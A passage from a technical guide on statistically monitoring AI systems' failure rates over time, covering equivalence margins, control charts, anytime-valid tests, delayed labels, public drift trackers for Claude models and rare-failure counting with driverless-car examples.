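| Answers per wave | Five-month drift compatible with a flat line | Five-month drift that a trend test detects 80% of the time | Smallest margin with an 80% chance of certification |
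|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±6.2 points | 8.9 points | ±1.85 points a month |
| 1,000 | ±3.4 points | 4.9 points | ±1.01 points a month |
| 4,100 | ±1.7 points | 2.4 points | ±0.50 points a month |

These numbers assume that the true slope is zero. If the rate is rising by a quarter of a point a month, which is inside the margin, an 80% chance of certification requires almost 12,000 answers per wave. A fixed panel, which repeats the same questions in every wave, needs fewer answers. If results on the same question have a correlation of 0.7 between waves, about 1,200 questions are enough, though the conclusion then applies only to those questions.

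If monthly shocks to the failure rate have a standard deviation above 0.7 points, the evaluator needs more than six waves to have an 80% chance of certifying that the rate is stable within a half-point margin, no matter how many answers each wave includes.

A negligible slope also doesn't rule out a temporary rise. To show that the rate stayed within a tolerance throughout, the evaluator can run an equivalence test on each of the 15 pairs of waves and require all of them to pass. With 300 answers per wave, the 90% interval for each difference is ±6.2 points, so even six identical measured rates could not establish a tolerance of six points. With 4,100 answers per wave, the interval is ±1.7 points, and a tolerance of five points becomes realistic. Requiring every comparison to pass is conservative, so a stable rate will often fail the test.

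### Choosing the margin

An evaluator can work out the margin from the harm a change would do. Suppose a chatbot answers 200,000 election questions a month. A rise of 2.5 percentage points in its failure rate means 5,000 more failures a month. If the election authority would warn the public about an increase of that size, the margin is 2.5 points over the five months, or half a point a month.

The limits for an increase and a decrease can differ, since a rising failure rate usually does more harm than a falling one. An evaluator who only needs to rule out deterioration can drop one of the two tests, which reduces the sample in the example from 4,100 to about 3,000 answers per wave.

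Expressing the margin as a length of time can help. Dixon and Pechmann (2005), in *A statistical test to show negligible trend*, proposed calling a trend in an animal population negligible if it was too slow to halve or double the population within 20 years, with 10 years as a looser alternative. Only one of the four amphibian populations in their examples gave significant evidence of a negligible trend.

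A small margin per month or per year can allow a large total drift. Statistics Netherlands' *Indices and trends (TRIM)* describes a program for analysing wildlife counts. The current version, rtrim, classifies a trend as stable if its 95% interval includes zero and stays within 5% a year in either direction (*R/trim_overall.R*). A population could shrink by almost 2.5% a year and still qualify, which would halve it in 27 years. *Effectiveness of the European Natura 2000 network* (Marchowski, Ławicki and colleagues, 2020) used an earlier version on counts of the greater scaup, a diving duck. It described the duck's numbers in Denmark as stable, although the average count there had fallen from about 30,000 in 1988–1991 to 11,000 in 2015–2018. Similarly, a margin of half a point a month allows a drift of 12 points over two years, so evaluators should state the total drift that their margin allows.

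Some researchers base the margin on measurement noise instead. *Making two action heads agree* (2026), a machine-learning paper, used a margin of 2%. Controls with no true effect showed at most 1.44%, and the weakest effect the paper treats as real was 5.93%. A margin chosen this way separates real effects from noise, but it doesn't establish that a 2% effect is harmless.

The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the interval. Otherwise, they could declare any rate stable by choosing a margin slightly larger than the interval, such as 1.1 for an interval of ±1.04.

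Koobs and Koning (2026) argue in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that fixed margins are rarely justifiable and that researchers should report the smallest margin the data support. In the example, that margin is 1.04 points a month. An election authority that tolerates 1.5 points and one that tolerates only half a point can both use this result. Critics reply that such a margin passes its own test by construction, so it can't confirm anything. Koobs and Koning accept this but consider it irrelevant, because they treat the margin as an upper limit on the change, not as a test result.

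Their guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the confidence level in advance, rather than trying several and keeping the one with the most convenient margin. They also offer a method that allows trying several levels, but it gives wider margins. Drug regulators still require a fixed margin. An evaluator can use a fixed margin for the verdict and also report the smallest supported margin for readers with other needs.

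### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the drift lies within the margin. It combines the data with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the evaluator believed about the slope beforehand. *Living on the edge*, a study of songbirds, reports a credible interval and a probability of change for each population trend. For the flat line in the example and a margin of half a point a month, three priors centred on zero give these results:

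| Prior for the monthly slope | Probability within the margin before the data | After six waves of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide | Close to 0% | 57% |
| Standard deviation of 0.5 points | 68% | 80% |
| Standard deviation of 0.25 points | 95% | 97% |

Nearly all of the 97% comes from the evaluator's prior, so it is not strong evidence of stability. With 4,100 answers per wave, all three priors give a probability above 99%. A Bayesian report should therefore show the probability before and after the data are included, and under more than one prior. The company that runs the system and its critics may reasonably start from different priors.

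### Four verdicts

An evaluator can turn the estimated slope into one of four verdicts, checking the conditions in this order:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Stable within the margin | The 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin |
| Worsening | The 95% interval lies entirely above zero |
| Improving | The 95% interval lies entirely below zero |
| Undetermined | Any other case |

The order of the checks matters when a sample is large enough to detect a tiny trend. The slope can then be significantly different from zero and still inside the margin, which Tomek and colleagues interpret as a real difference too small to matter. This result counts as stable under the rule above. The code in rtrim checks for a trend first and would classify it as a moderate increase or decrease. Either order is defensible if the evaluator chooses it in advance and publishes the slope.

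With a margin of half a point a month, the flat line from 300 answers per wave is undetermined. A useful report would add that, based on the 90% interval, the failure rate could have risen or fallen by about five points over the five months. The slow rise from 80 to 101 failures counts as worsening, with a slope of 1.4 points a month and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.7. Because that interval starts below 0.5, the evidence does not show that the trend exceeds the margin. An evaluator who wants to claim that it does can test for it separately. *A statistical test to show negligible trend* (2008), a reply in the debate over Dixon and Pechmann's method, also discusses this option.

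Based on the slope alone, the verdict for both the temporary rise and the late step would be "undetermined." The verdict for the late step should be "worsening" if the evaluator chose a change-point test beforehand and it finds an upward step. The direction of the temporary rise remains undetermined, but the report should say that the rate moved. With larger samples, the slope for the temporary rise could pass the equivalence test. A significant chi-square result should therefore rule out a verdict of "stable" unless the differences between waves also pass their own equivalence tests.

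Some parts of a system can be stable while others change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a fixed model's answers in June and August. One component of its bias had halved while another was unchanged, and the model had begun to refuse two veterinary questions. Testing each type of question separately would reveal such differences, but it needs much larger samples. If the 300 answers in each wave cover three types equally, the standard error of each type's slope is 1.1 percentage points a month. A type's failure rate would then have to drift by about 15 points over the five months for the trend test to detect it 80% of the time.

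## Control charts and tests that run continuously

The tests described so far are run once, on a finished series. An evaluator watching a live system wants a result after every wave, but an ordinary test repeated that often raises too many false alarms, as Li's rolling z-test did. Control charts make false alarms rare and their frequency predictable. A newer family of tests limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

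### Common causes, special causes and the p-chart

Walter Shewhart, who devised the control chart in the 1920s, distinguished two sources of variation, now called common causes and special causes. Common-cause variation is the scatter that a process produces when it runs as usual. Special-cause variation has a specific origin that someone can find and perhaps remove. For a chatbot, chance differences between samples and the model's random choice of words are common causes, and a faulty update is a special cause. A process that shows only common-cause variation is "in control", even if its failure rate is unacceptably high.

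Charting has two phases. In the first, the evaluator collects baseline waves, calculates limits from them and investigates any wave that falls outside. If that wave had a special cause, such as an outage, the evaluator drops it and recalculates. In the second phase, the evaluator freezes the limits and compares each new wave with them. The standard chart for a failure rate is the p-chart, with limits three standard errors from the baseline rate $\bar p$:

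$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

For a baseline rate of 5% and 200 outputs per wave, the limits are 0.4% and 9.6%, so the chart signals when a wave has 20 or more failures, or none. Much rarer failures need a different kind of chart.

The average run length is the expected number of waves until a chart signals. If the true rate stays at 5%, each wave has a 0.27% chance of falling outside the limits, so false alarms come about once in 370 waves. If the rate rises to 7%, the chance per wave is 6.9%, and the chart takes about 14 waves on average to signal. There is a 37% chance that 14 waves will pass without a signal, so with weekly waves, a 40% increase in failures could easily go unnoticed for more than three months. The p-chart detects large changes much faster, taking about two waves on average to signal a jump to 10%.

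These figures assume the evaluator knows the baseline rate exactly. Twenty baseline waves contain 4,000 outputs, so the estimated rate has a standard error of 0.34 points. If the estimate is one standard error too low, the chart signals at 19 failures instead of 20, and false alarms occur about once every 170 waves.

*Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) addresses this problem for models that predict an outcome from data. Its chart tracks the direction in which each new data point would push the fitted model's parameters. These pushes average roughly zero while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Two nested loops set the chart's limits. The outer loop resamples the training data and refits the model many times to reproduce the uncertainty of the baseline. The inner loop simulates future data by drawing from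 the points that the outer sample left out.

In a simulation with 2,000 training points and a target of one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the bootstrapped limits kept the false alarm rate close to the target. An earlier method, which sets aside half the data to calculate the limits, produced more than 60 false alarms per 1,000 observations. The comparison disadvantages the earlier method, which its developers intended for much larger datasets. Outsiders can't refit a commercial model, but they can resample their own baseline waves to see how much the limits of a p-chart might vary.

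### EWMA and CUSUM charts

A p-chart judges each wave alone and forgets it. Two other charts accumulate evidence from one wave to the next. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) mixes the latest rate $x_t$ with the previous average:

$$z_t=\lambda x_t+(1-\lambda)z_{t-1}, \qquad \text{limits: } \bar p \pm L\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

A small weight $\lambda$ gives the chart a long memory, which helps with small changes but delays its response to large ones. With $\lambda=0.2$ and $L=3$, the limits are a third as wide as those of the p-chart, from 3.5% to 6.5%. (They should be narrower still in the first few waves, before the average has built up its full variation.)

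The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the failures beyond an allowance $k$ and starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative. If $X_t$ is the number of failures in wave $t$,

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+X_t-k),$$

and the chart signals when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. A sensible allowance is 12 failures, halfway between the 10 expected at a rate of 5% and the 14 expected at 7%. A threshold of 12 then keeps false alarms about as rare as on the p-chart. This version detects only a rise, and an evaluator who also wants to detect a fall runs a second sum in the other direction.

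Here are five waves after a rise to about 7%, on charts that stood at their baseline beforehand:

| Failures in 200 outputs | p-chart (signals at 20) | EWMA (signals above 6.54%) | CUSUM (signals at 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | 5.30% | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 5.84% | 5 |
| 11 | 11 | 5.77% | 4 |
| 18 | 18 | 6.42% | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | **6.63%** | **13** |

No single wave is remarkable, but both cumulative charts signal at the fifth. On average, the three charts compare as follows:

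| Chart | Waves between false alarms | Waves to detect a rise to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| p-chart | 370 | 14 |
| EWMA | about 500 | about 7 |
| CUSUM | about 430 | 6 to 7 |

Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, found a similar difference between methods in medical imaging. The team, led from the US Food and Drug Administration, charted how unusual each incoming image was. Three-sigma limits worked well for detecting single images of the wrong kind, and CUSUM worked well for detecting small, persistent drifts.

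### When the variation is not binomial

All these limits assume that waves differ only by sampling noise. If the true rate also varies between waves with a standard deviation of one point, and the evaluator regards this as normal, the p-chart's false alarms increase from one in 370 waves to roughly one in 80. Larger samples make the problem worse, because reducing the sampling noise narrows the limits but doesn't reduce the variation in the true rate. With 2,000 outputs per wave, nearly one wave in five would fall outside the limits.

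In 2002 the statistician David Laney proposed a correction that measures the actual variation between neighbouring waves. The evaluator first expresses each rate as a distance from the baseline in standard errors, $z_t=(\hat p_t-\bar p)/\sigma_t$, then calculates

$$\sigma_z=\frac{\text{average of }|z_t-z_{t-1}|}{1.128}$$

and sets the limits at $\bar p\pm3\,\sigma_t\,\sigma_z$. The divisor converts the average gap between neighbours into a standard deviation. With 2,000 outputs per wave, the corrected limits in this example would be about 1.7% and 8.3%, compared with 3.5% and 6.5% before.

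The correction can also narrow the limits when the panel of questions is fixed. Asking the same questions in each wave removes much of the variation between waves, so ordinary binomial limits are too wide. If results on the same question have a correlation of 0.7 between waves, the limits for 200 questions narrow from 0.4% and 9.6% to 2.5% and 7.5%.

Because Laney's formula compares neighbouring points, a slow drift during the baseline barely widens the limits, but frequent real changes do widen them. If a company breaks and repairs its system every other week, the formula will count those changes as common-cause variation, and the chart will not signal even though the product is plainly unstable. The evaluator should therefore find out why the variation is larger than binomial before widening the limits.

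### A changing mix of questions

A chart of live traffic can also signal because the mix of questions has shifted. If easy questions fail 2% of the time and hard ones 14%, the overall rate rises from 5% to 6.8% when the hard share grows from 25% to 40%.

A case-mix adjustment gives every output $i$ its own expected chance of failure, $p_i$, and charts the difference between observed and expected failures. The limits are

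$$\pm 3\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

If 80 of the 200 questions are hard, the evaluator expects 13.6 failures and treats only a count below 4 or above 23 as a signal. Wu and Apley note that healthcare monitoring uses a similar method to adjust for differences between patients.

In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) takes the adjustment further for models that predict which US mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, early repayments surge, and a model can get the total wrong while still ranking the loans correctly. Xu takes each month's number of early repayments as given and tests only which loans were repaid. This removes the overall level from the calculation and leaves the slope, which measures how strongly repayment follows the model's scores.

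On data from January 2016 to August 2025, the monitor for the level first signalled in January 2018, both for a model retrained every January and for a frozen one. The test for a slope below its permitted minimum never signalled for either model, so recalibrating the predicted total might be enough. The same idea could work for a chatbot's failures. If a chatbot fails 30 of 200 questions, an evaluator can check whether they are the kind it usually fails.

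### Resetting the baseline after an update

When a company announces an update, the old control limits may no longer describe normal operation. In Xu's development data, a rule for detecting a changed slope signalled an improvement in January 2005, the month of the retrained model's first refit after monitoring began. The first alarm after a known update is useful, but if the failure rate has changed permanently, the old chart will keep signalling, and the evaluator will need new limits to detect the next fault.

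Resetting a control chart's baseline at every update can hide a slow drift. Suppose a company updates its system every ten waves, and each update adds half a point to the failure rate. After four updates the rate has risen from 5% to 7%, but each new baseline includes the latest increase, so every chart looks in control. Comparing neighbouring periods doesn't help much, because with 2,000 outputs in each period, a half-point difference is only 0.7 standard errors. Comparing the first period with the last makes the drift easier to detect, because that difference is 2.7 standard errors.

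The evaluator can keep two control charts. One restarts after each update and is used to detect new faults. The other never restarts and uses the original baseline, or a maximum acceptable rate, as its reference. The second chart requires comparable questions and a stable grader throughout, because the effects of a change in either would also accumulate over the years.

The evaluator should also write down beforehand what justifies a reset. A published update is a good reason. The evaluator should not reset after an unexplained alarm, because that would make the suspected fault part of the new baseline.

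### Betting against a failure rate

Every control chart eventually raises a false alarm. The CUSUM above has about a one in five chance of raising one in 100 waves without a change. A false alarm does little harm if an engineer responds by checking the servers. But an auditor who would respond by publishing an accusation might want a limit on the risk of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring, however long it lasts and however often anyone looks at the data.

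An e-process provides this. It is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and, if the null hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the evaluator chooses to stop. It works like a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair or unfavourable under the null. For a null of "the failure rate is at most 5%" and a bet that it is really 7%, the evaluator multiplies the wealth after each output by

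$$\frac{0.07}{0.05}=1.4 \ \text{ for a failure,} \qquad \frac{0.93}{0.95}\approx0.979 \ \text{ for a pass.}$$

If the true rate is exactly 5%, the expected factor is $0.05\times1.4+0.95\times0.979=1$, so the gambler gains nothing on average. At lower rates the gambler loses. A large gain is therefore evidence against the null, and Ville's inequality states how strong:

$$P\left(\text{wealth } E_t \text{ ever reaches } \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\le\alpha .$$

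To limit the risk of a false alarm to 5%, the evaluator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. The wealth starts at 1, and after the four waves in the table above, with 13, 16, 11 and 18 failures, it would be 1.5, 6.4, 4.7 and 42. The evaluator could declare in the fourth wave that the failure rate had exceeded 5%, even without having planned to stop then.

A CUSUM is almost the same bet on a logarithmic scale, with a floor that keeps the wealth from falling below the starting stake. Without that floor, the wealth would shrink during a long stable period and have to recover before the test could detect a rise in the failure rate. At a true rate of 5%, it typically halves with each wave of 200 outputs, so after 20 waves it is about a millionth of the starting stake.

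One remedy is to divide the initial stake among many possible starting dates. If wave $j$ gets a share of $1/(j(j+1))$, the shares add up to 1 and the guarantee still holds. The average delays are roughly these:

| Method | False alarms at a constant 5% | Waves to detect 7% from the start | Waves to detect 7% after 20 stable waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | One in 430 waves | 6 to 7 | 6 to 7 |
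| Single bet | At most a 5% chance, ever | 4 | 22 |
| Bet divided among starting dates | At most a 5% chance, ever | 5 | 12 |

A CUSUM is the better tool for detecting a fault soon after it appears. The divided bet takes about twice as long in the last column, but its guarantee holds however long the test runs. The delays for the bets assume that the evaluator updates the wealth after every output.

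### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence applies the same guarantee to estimation. It gives a new interval after each output, and the probability that any of these intervals misses the true rate is at most 5%. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate each time it is computed. The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider. After 2,000 outputs with a measured failure rate of 5%, an ordinary interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.0%, and one common type of confidence sequence, tuned to that sample size, gives an interval from about 3.5% to 6.5%.

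Dividing the 5% risk among all the looks in advance would also work, but it gives wider intervals when there are many looks. In Xu's simulations with 240 monthly looks, the confidence sequence was 0.044 wide, compared with about 0.06 for two ways of dividing the risk. With 36 looks, the widths were similar.

A confidence sequence for a constant rate does not by itself describe a rate that changes, so Xu starts a new sequence every month and raises an alarm when no single value lies inside all of them. When the slope is constant, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months in theory and was far longer in simulations. For the retrained model, about 6% of simulated 144-month histories with a constant slope produced any alarm.

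### Which hypothesis an alarm rejects

The bet above tests whether the failure rate ever exceeded 5%, not whether it was constant. A system whose rate falls from 5% to 1% and climbs back to 4% is unstable, but the null hypothesis is true and the bet should not trigger an alarm. A system with a constant rate of 7% will trigger one, so an alarm alone does not show that the system got worse.

The null hypothesis also requires the failure rate to stay at or below 5% at every moment. If the rate varies between 4% and 6% for ordinary reasons, it sometimes exceeds that limit, and the test no longer guarantees that the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. An evaluator who accepts such variation should set the limit at 6% or 7%. Answers that fail together also break the guarantee, because one bad web page that makes 20 answers wrong multiplies the stake by 1.4 twenty times.

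A bet on one failure rate can also miss a violation at another. If the true rate is 6%, the bet on 7% would take about 80 waves to grow to 20. Adaptive bets remove the need to guess the rate in advance by re-estimating it from past outputs before each new output.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, test the worst part of a system instead of its average. Their null is that no group making up at least 5% of cases has an accuracy below a chosen threshold. The auditor may choose each case based on earlier results and stop at any time. Choosing cases this way would bias an estimate of the overall failure rate upward, since an auditor who looks for failures will find more than users do. The test remains valid because, under the null, the bet isn't profitable on any group that large.

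They tried it on a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. People had labelled 28 categories in 81 notes. Overall agreement was 88%, but it ranged from 58% to 100% by category. The threshold was 83%. An automated auditor given only the text of the queries learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Divided bets with adaptive estimates detected the failure most often. In some experiments, about 20 cases were enough to detect it.

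Passing such an audit is harder to interpret. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues also test a second null, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set number of cases. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this null before the auditor has used all of those cases. In their simulations, weak auditors often passed systems that had a real failure mode. A pass is therefore little evidence that the system has no failing group unless the auditor was good at finding failures. Neither null is about whether the system has changed.

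### Conformal martingales

To test constancy itself, an evaluator needs a null such as exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations carries no information. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, build on a method called a conformal test martingale, which bets against this null:

1. Give each observation a score for how strange it is, for example the gap between a model's prediction and the true value.
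2. Calculate the share of scores so far that are at least as high as the newest one, breaking ties at random. If the order carries no information, this share $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Bet on where the next $p$ will fall, by multiplying the wealth by $1+\epsilon(p-0.5)$. With $\epsilon=-1$, an unusually strange observation with $p=0.1$ multiplies it by 1.4.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth crosses the threshold, as in any other e-process.

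The null hypothesis of exchangeability is often too strict for a deployed system. If a hospital's patients become younger and easier to diagnose, the data are no longer exchangeable, but no alarm is needed. WATCH therefore reweights the old data to resemble the new inputs, then uses a martingale to test whether the scores still look normal. A second martingale tests the inputs alone. If only the main martingale signals, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both signal, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the reweighting to correct.

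Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with methods that track the model's errors directly. After a harmful change, the average delays in observations were:

| Dataset | WATCH, limited risk of any false alarm | Error tracking, same guarantee | WATCH with restarts | Error tracking with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
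| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The first two methods have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The versions with restarts allow an average of one false alarm per 20,000 observations. WATCH is three to five times faster under the first guarantee, but under the second its advantage is small on one dataset and absent on another. Much of the large gap therefore seems to come from an inefficient comparison method rather than from a general weakness of tracking errors.

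The first four versions of the paper also left out a condition that the general theory needs. Prinster and colleagues published a counterexample and a correction. They state that the condition holds in the setting they tested, so the omission does not affect their experimental results. A larger obstacle for chatbots is that WATCH needs the true answer soon after each prediction.

### Missing and late labels

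It often takes time to learn whether an AI system's output was right. A bank may discover that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains, and a hospital may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was correct. Charting the failure rate too early can make it look too low. If the true rate is 5% and 60% of failures come to light within a month, a month-old wave will show a rate of 3%, which looks like an improvement on older waves. Comparing every wave at the same age, such as 30 days, avoids this false improvement, provided that failures don't start coming to light faster or slower.

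Many monitors use proxies that need no labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and industry documents, describes shifts in inputs and predictions as common substitutes for measured performance. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2023) instead charts a network's internal representation of each input, which requires access to the model.

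Such proxies can quickly detect problems with the inputs. Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a hospital that processes 100 chest X-rays a day. When the share of images that didn't belong there rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%, their charts detected the change within two days. But the charts didn't measure how many wrong diagnoses those images would cause. Practical experience is also limited. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier review that found little evidence or guidance on monitoring the performance of AI in healthcare.

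Proxies fail when the correct answer changes and the inputs do not. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, injected artificial drift into a public dataset of about 590,000 card transactions and withheld the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of proxies detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. No proxy based on the inputs alone could have detected those changes, because the inputs looked the same. Similarly, when a polling date moves, users ask a chatbot the same question and it gives the same answer with the same confidence, even though that answer is now wrong.

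Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence does not solve this. Solozobov points out that the method assumes the confidence is still well calibrated, and a change in the correct answers undermines that assumption. An evaluator can use proxies to decide when to collect labels sooner, but only labels can show that the failure rate has stayed the same. Even a small random sample that people grade promptly in each wave provides direct evidence about the failure rate, which a large volume of unlabelled traffic can't.

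### Public trackers that run every day

Coding and mathematics questions avoid this delay because a program can check the answers at once. Several people have used such questions to track commercial models publicly. In September 2026, a developer who writes as NinjaHawk started LiveNerf, which tests Anthropic's Opus 5.5 daily through Claude Code. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports no statistically significant decline.

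The project first tried 2,336 questions four times each. About 97% were always right or always wrong, so NinjaHawk built a fixed panel from 78 questions whose results varied, and added 12 control questions. The first ten days served as the baseline:

| Days | Accuracy | Change from baseline | Standard error | Median output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 58.4% | – | – | 588 tokens |
| 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 points | 1.8 | 606 tokens |
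| 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 points | 1.8 | 594 tokens |

This is a careful design for an amateur project, with a threshold registered in advance and public logs. The steady output length is weak evidence against a cut in reasoning effort. But the 90% interval for the last ten days runs from −4.5 to +1.5 points, so the data support stability only to within about 4.5 points. The design had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop and would usually have missed a two-point drop.

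This panel has no easy questions, so it can miss new failures on them. If an update made the model fail 1% of the roughly 2,100 questions it had always answered correctly, the overall failure rate would rise by almost one percentage point, which is more than a tenth of its original level. The 78 questions would not reveal this increase, and 12 control questions would be unlikely to reveal it.

LiveNerf also uses the same version of Claude Code throughout. This makes it easier to isolate a change in the model, but the tracker can miss faults in the newer versions of Claude Code that ordinary users receive.

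Another tracker, by MarginLab, has run 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, an unsigned news summary, a change must exceed 13.8 points to be significant on a single day, 4.8 points over 350 runs and 2.3 points over 1,400. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, a user who posted the tracker pointed to a significant drop of about 4% over a month. A co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, replied that 50 tasks run once a day are too few. He would run 300 tasks five or ten times a day, at least 30 times as many runs as MarginLab's.

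A better chart could detect a drop sooner from the same runs. If the model passes about 55% of the tasks and the daily results vary like independent coin tosses, testing each day at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year. A chart with three-sigma limits would produce about one, but would take about 130 days to detect a lasting drop of four percentage points. A CUSUM chart tuned to a drop of that size would take about 20 days, with the same rate of false alarms as the three-sigma chart.

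More runs and better charts can't reveal a fault that the tasks never trigger, such as the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions resumed after an hour of inactivity.

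## Rare failures and evidence that spans updates

A sample of 300 answers is enough to track a failure that occurs 30% of the time, but it will almost never contain one that occurs once in a million conversations. For rare failures, the evaluator counts failures in actual use and divides by the exposure, measured in units such as miles driven, hours of operation or millions of conversations.

### Counting failures against exposure

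The usual model for such counts is the Poisson process, in which failures occur independently of each other. Its intensity $\lambda$ is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. If the intensity is constant, the probability of exactly $k$ failures in an exposure $T$ is

$$P(N=k)=\frac{(\lambda T)^k e^{-\lambda T}}{k!}.$$

A stationary failure rate means a constant $\lambda$. If the rate changes over time, the expected number of failures is the area under the curve $\lambda(t)$. Small counts vary a lot by chance, so when an evaluator expects 10 failures, anything from 4 to 17 is unremarkable. One faulty update that harms a thousand users at once violates the assumption that failures are independent, so the evaluator should count it as one incident.

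A record with no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. At a rate of $\lambda$ over exposure $T$, the probability of seeing no failures is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about $3/T$, or $3/n$ for $n$ separate trials, which is known as the rule of three. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, had driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles by June 2026 without a crash that caused serious injury. This gives an upper bound of 0.045 such crashes per million miles, compared with a rate of 0.15 for human drivers in the same areas. Choosing a city because of its clean record makes the bound somewhat too low.

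Detecting a change takes much more exposure. Suppose an evaluator compares two periods of equal length, and the rate in the second is $r$ times the rate in the first. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half whatever its mean, so for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level, the expected number of failures per period at the old rate must be about

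$$m=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{2(\sqrt r-1)^2}.$$

The mileages below use rates close to Waymo's for crashes that set off an airbag (0.3 per million miles) and crashes with serious injuries (0.01):

| Change in the rate | Failures expected per period at the old rate | Miles per period at 0.3 per million | Miles per period at 0.01 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 23 | 77 million | 2.3 billion |
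| Halving | 46 | 150 million | 4.6 billion |
| Rise by half | 78 | 260 million | 7.8 billion |

Detecting a halving of the failure rate takes twice as much exposure as detecting a doubling because the second period contains fewer failures. If the evaluator already knows the old rate precisely, the new period needs only about half the exposure in the table.

### Trends in the timing of failures

When failures are few, their exact positions carry more information than monthly totals. Take a fast-growing chatbot with 12 serious failures in its first 10 million conversations:

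| Month | Conversations (millions) | Failures, by millions of conversations since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0, 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.1, 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.0, 5.2 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 6.9, 8.8 |

There are two failures every month, so a monthly chart is perfectly flat. Per conversation, the failures are thinning out. The Laplace test checks for this by comparing the average position of the $n$ failures with the midpoint of the exposure:

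$$U=\frac{\bar t-T/2}{T/\sqrt{12n}}=\frac{2.8-5}{0.83}=-2.64$$

With a constant intensity, $U$ falls outside ±1.96 about one time in twenty. A negative value means that failures are becoming rarer.

The power-law or Crow–AMSAA model, which the statistician Larry Crow developed for US Army equipment, estimates how fast the rate is changing. It assumes that the expected number of failures up to exposure $t$ is $at^\beta$. Failures are slowing if $\beta$ is below 1, steady if it equals 1 and speeding up if it is above 1. The estimate is

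$$\hat\beta=\frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(T/t_i)}=\frac{12}{23.7}=0.51,$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.83. The current intensity is $\hat\beta n/T$, or 0.6 failures per million conversations, half the average since launch. If the curve continued, the next 10 million conversations would bring about five failures.

That condition may not hold after an update. The curve describes engineers gradually finding and fixing faults, and a new model can introduce faults that the curve does not account for. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against basing safety claims for driverless cars on extrapolated trends in disengagements, the occasions when the automation hands over to a human.

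To monitor continuously, an evaluator can chart the gap between each failure and the next. If failures occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per conversation, the probability of a gap shorter than $g$ conversations is $1-e^{-\lambda g}$. With one failure per million conversations, a gap under 10,000 conversations has a 1% chance of occurring, and doubling the rate raises this to 2%. A single short gap is therefore weak evidence that the rate has risen. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which combines successive gaps, detects a lasting rise much sooner than judging each gap separately.

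### How much an earlier version's record is worth

All of these calculations assume that the exposure comes from one system. If a company updates its cars every 10 million miles and the cars have 0.3 airbag crashes per million miles, each version will have about three such crashes before the next replaces it. Detecting a doubling between two versions would take 77 million miles of driving by each. The evaluator can pool the versions, but this assumes much of what a stability claim is supposed to establish. The alternative is to use only the current version's record, which provides almost no data.

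Testing has severe limits even when the system never changes. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), examined how anyone could show that software meets targets such as one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Suppose a system has run for $n$ hours without failing and the evaluator began with no opinion about its rate. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives the chance that it will get through another $m$ hours:

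$$P(\text{no failure in the next } m)=\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda m}\,n e^{-\lambda n}\,d\lambda=\frac{n}{n+m}$$

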